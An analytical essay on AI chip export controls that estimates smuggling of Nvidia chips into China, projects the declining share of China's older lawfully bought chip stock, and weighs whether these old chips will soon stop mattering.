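Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways and combined the results. One starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 of them, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported, a gap of about 111,000 H100e.

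Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million H100e. But prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI allows for this, and its median estimate from this method is 530,000.

The other method multiplies the number of vendors inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median is 700,000 H100e, and the combined estimate is 660,000.

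ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e. The two estimates are similar, but they support each other less than independent estimates would, because both draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's model of the vendors. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from 2025, when Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were fast Blackwells.

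The total may have grown a great deal since. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article dated 4 December, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They don't specify which models, or whether the figure includes cooling and other equipment, which roughly doubles a chip's power use. If the figure includes that equipment and all the chips are H100s, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.1 million H100e. If it counts only the chips and all of them are B200s, it is about 3.8 million. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the estimate, so outsiders can't easily check it.

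The public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

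Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in these statistics at no less than about $11 billion for 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight B200s, the servers would add about 550,000 H100e, more than 80 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years. The old lawful stock would then be about 13 percent of the computing power in China.

### Shares of the world total

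Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and China's lawful purchases of 460,000 H100e made up 2.3 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million H100e, and possibly only 12 million, were running at the time, because data centers need months to install new chips. Lawful sales of the older chips to China had practically stopped by April 2025, so buyers had had time to install them. Those chips therefore made up closer to 3 or 4 percent of the running total.

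Published figures for China's overall share vary with what they count:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This excludes smuggled and rented chips.
- About 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to China, by Epoch AI's count from customs records and Chinese production. The same count assigns 72 percent to the United States.
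- ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e comes to about 14 percent, because it includes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

The world total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. Adding Nvidia's shipments, those two quarters of TPUs, and Huawei's output to the 2025 total gives about 47 million H100e, before counting Amazon's chips, AMD's, or the other two quarters of TPUs. A total of 50 million by the end of 2026 is therefore reasonable, and the chips China bought through 2025 would make up less than 1 percent of it.

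### Projecting the share

If the old stock gets no new chips, its share of the world total changes as follows:

*share(t) = share(0) × ((1 − a) ÷ g)^t*

Here *a* is the annual attrition rate, *g* is the factor by which the world stock grows each year, and *t* is the number of years. With 5 percent attrition and growth of 2.5 times a year, the share is multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 2.5 = 0.38 each year. Over three years the factor is 0.055, so a share of 2.3 percent falls to 0.13 percent.

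The table gives the share at the end of 2028 for different assumptions, starting from 2.3 percent at the end of 2025.

| Annual attrition | World stock grows 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.64% | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 0.58% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| 9% | 0.51% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

The final share falls by only a fifth between the lowest attrition rate and the highest, but more than tenfold between the slowest growth and the fastest. Even if no old chip ever failed, the share would fall to 0.15 percent with growth of 2.5 times a year.

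The growth rates in the table cover the range seen in recent years. World capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It tripled in 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year that Epoch AI measured. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone, which has a longer record, grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019. Epoch AI found that at this pace, older generations fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction.

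Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is the growth rate of additions rather than of the total stock, but if it holds steady, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for *g*.

Growth could slow because money is limited. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centers and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and doesn't expect it to keep multiplying unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But slower spending growth would not preserve the old stock's share for long. If the world added 30 million H100e each year from 2026 through 2028, the total would reach 110 million, and the old stock's share would still fall to about 0.36 percent.

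The old stock's share falls more slowly within China because the country's supply of new chips grows more slowly. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, the total computing power in China grows by a factor of about 1.5 by the count above, or 1.75 with 550,000 H100e of newly smuggled chips. If those rates continued, the old stock would still make up 4 to 6 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2028. It would not fall below 1 percent until about 2031 or 2032, compared with 2026 for its share of the world total. Larger imports or many failures among the ageing chips could bring those dates forward.

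H100e may also understate how fast old chips' share of some kinds of work is shrinking. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold pace, a 2.3 percent share would fall to 0.02 percent in three years. The H20's strength in running models would give the Chinese stock a higher starting share of this work, but that share would fall just as fast.

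### What 100,000 chips can train

The number of operations a group of chips can perform in a training run is

*operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds*

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. That total is 27 times the computation DeepSeek used for the main training stage of V3 and nearly three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

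China has roughly this many chips from its lawful H800 purchases alone. If 5 percent have failed each year, about 96,000 still work. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 39 percent of their 16-bit peak speed while training V3. At that speed, all 96,000 together would need 31 days.

In practice no one can use them together, because many companies own them. The time a training run takes depends on how many chips one developer can connect:

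| H800s in one cluster | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 2,048, the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months |
| 16,384, the most DeepSeek's network design could connect | 6 months |
| 96,000, all that probably still work | 1 month |

The table assumes that large clusters work as efficiently as DeepSeek's small one, but they usually don't, because chips spend more time waiting for data as their number grows. High-Flyer's A100 cluster, for example, wasted about a quarter of its capacity when it trained a model on 640 chips. If slow links halved the average speed of 96,000 H800s, the run would take two months instead of one. Divided ownership is therefore a much bigger obstacle than slow links. A government or a large company could partly overcome it by buying or renting H800s from other owners and moving them to one site.

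A training run of 10²⁶ operations is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, but if the trend continued, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. A run that size would take all of China's working H800s more than four years.

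The largest data centers have grown just as far beyond the old stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025. Epoch AI dates the first site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s to September 2024 and finds that the computing power of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. At that rate, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s by December 2026, about 15 times the computing power of all working H800s combined.

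The chips China bought through 2025 probably still provide about 390,000 H100e, again assuming 5 percent attrition. OpenAI had a similar amount, 386,000 H100e, at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and used it to develop its models and serve hundreds of millions of people. China's stock is less useful because many companies own it and more than half of its computing power comes from H20s, which are slow at training.

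In an estimate of Chinese demand written for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino assigned 128,000 H100e to training. The surviving H800s amount to three quarters of that. His figure assumes that training clusters are active for only four months a year and supply about 298 million H100e-hours. If the surviving H800s were used for training all year at 80 percent of full use, they could supply 673 million H100e-hours, more than twice the estimated need.

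The H20s are just as important for running models. Those that still work come to about 200,000 H100e. If they were busy 55 percent of the time, they could meet nearly half of the inference demand Corvino estimated. These figures date from early 2026 and involve a lot of guesswork. Demand has probably grown since, so the old chips now meet a smaller share of it, but they would have been hard to replace.

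### Better methods on the same chips

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation by improving model design, training data and the training process. As a result, a fixed set of chips can train better models each year.

The best-known estimate of this effect comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

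Suppose a developer has the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 and wants a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. With today's methods, the job would take four years. By late 2029, 5 percent annual attrition would leave about 1,756 chips, but the job would also be smaller:

| Computing power needed halves every | Operations needed in late 2029 | Time on the surviving chips |
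|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| 8 months | 4 × 10²⁴ | 75 days |
| 14 months | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 months |
| No improvement | 10²⁶ | 4.7 years |

At the central estimate, a cluster that had lost a seventh of its chips over three years could train the model in two and a half months. If the world's computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the cluster's share of it would fall by a factor of 18 over the same period.

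The estimate ends in 2023 and relies on how well models predict text, which is only a rough measure of what they can do. DeepSeek-V3's roughly tenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B suggests that large gains have continued, but one comparison can't establish a trend. Some improvements may also work only on newer chips or in larger clusters than most owners of old chips have.

The price of running a model has fallen even faster. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. These are market prices, so they also reflect newer chips and competition between providers. An owner of old hardware benefits only from the part of the decline that comes from smaller models and better software. On the H20, LMSYS doubled output through software improvements alone, and switching to a smaller model of equal ability could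 increase it much more.

Owners of old chips can also skip training by downloading a model someone else has trained. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best models with freely available weights trailed the best closed models by four months. In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. An old chip can therefore run a model close to the frontier as long as the model fits in its server's memory. For many purposes, how many copies of a model owners can run matters more than which models they can train.

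### The argument that old chips will soon stop mattering

Shavit's expectation that old chips will become less of a problem belongs to a broader argument with several premises:

1. The old stock can only shrink.
2. The world's computing power will keep multiplying.
3. Owners of a tiny share of it can't do much that matters.
4. The old chips are too scattered for large training runs.
5. Better methods help the largest owners most, so small owners fall further behind.
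6. Governments will be able to oversee the new chips, which will soon provide nearly all computing power.

A single cohort shrinks slowly, especially when owners can get repairs, and it can gain chips only through smuggling or used chips from abroad. Every round of controls also creates another cohort. The one created by the November 2026 rule probably totals several hundred thousand H100e, mostly in newer chips.

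The best-supported premise is that the world's computing power will keep growing. The old chips' share of that power falls quickly even if the world only adds the same amount each year. The premise is less useful for judging how much the old chips matter to China, where computing power grows more slowly.

Whether a tiny share can matter depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China in total computing power, shares are the right measure, and the old stock is already close to irrelevant. If the aim is to prevent a particular use, such as a model that helps design weapons, the old chips matter as long as they can do the job. Google's 5 million H100e don't reduce what a cluster of 2,048 H800s can do. Those who consider the old stock insignificant can reply that governments and companies with far more computing power will also have better defences.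 That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a stronger model can find and fix flaws first, but less convincing for surveillance, because the people under surveillance don't have those resources.

Scattered ownership rules out the largest training runs. It matters much less for reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek and MiniMax did on 512 H800s each, and hardly at all for running finished models on separate servers. Demand for running models also gives owners a reason to keep their chips on. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for generated text appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it.

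*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that more efficient methods have two effects. More developers can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more with the chips it has (the performance effect). For example, a method that triples what 2,048 H800s can do also triples what the equivalent of 5 million H100s can do. The largest owners can therefore keep their lead and tend to reach new abilities first.

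Large owners also have more chips for the experiments that produce such methods, and ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why owners of old chips are unlikely to overtake the leaders, but the access effect they describe is the main reason to keep paying attention to those chips. An ability that only the largest companies have today may be within reach of a small cluster in a few years. The leaders' head start gives governments time to study a dangerous ability and prepare for its spread. That time is limited if Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, because the computing power needed for a given ability would fall to a tenth in a little over two years. If a model's weights become public,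 the head start could last only months. The leaders' advantage could also shrink in any task where extra computing power eventually stops improving the results.

The weakest premise is that governments will oversee the new chips. Most of China's computing power comes from smuggled or Chinese-made chips, and neither kind is under effective outside supervision. The A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s that China bought lawfully provide roughly 15 percent of the country's computing power. Elsewhere, Nvidia's location software is optional for chip owners, and Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act. Nvidia is expected to produce 50 times as much computing power in 2026 alone as China lawfully bought through 2025. If governments decide in 2030 to require a built-in check on every chip, the chips sold without one in the meantime will form a far larger old stock than today's.
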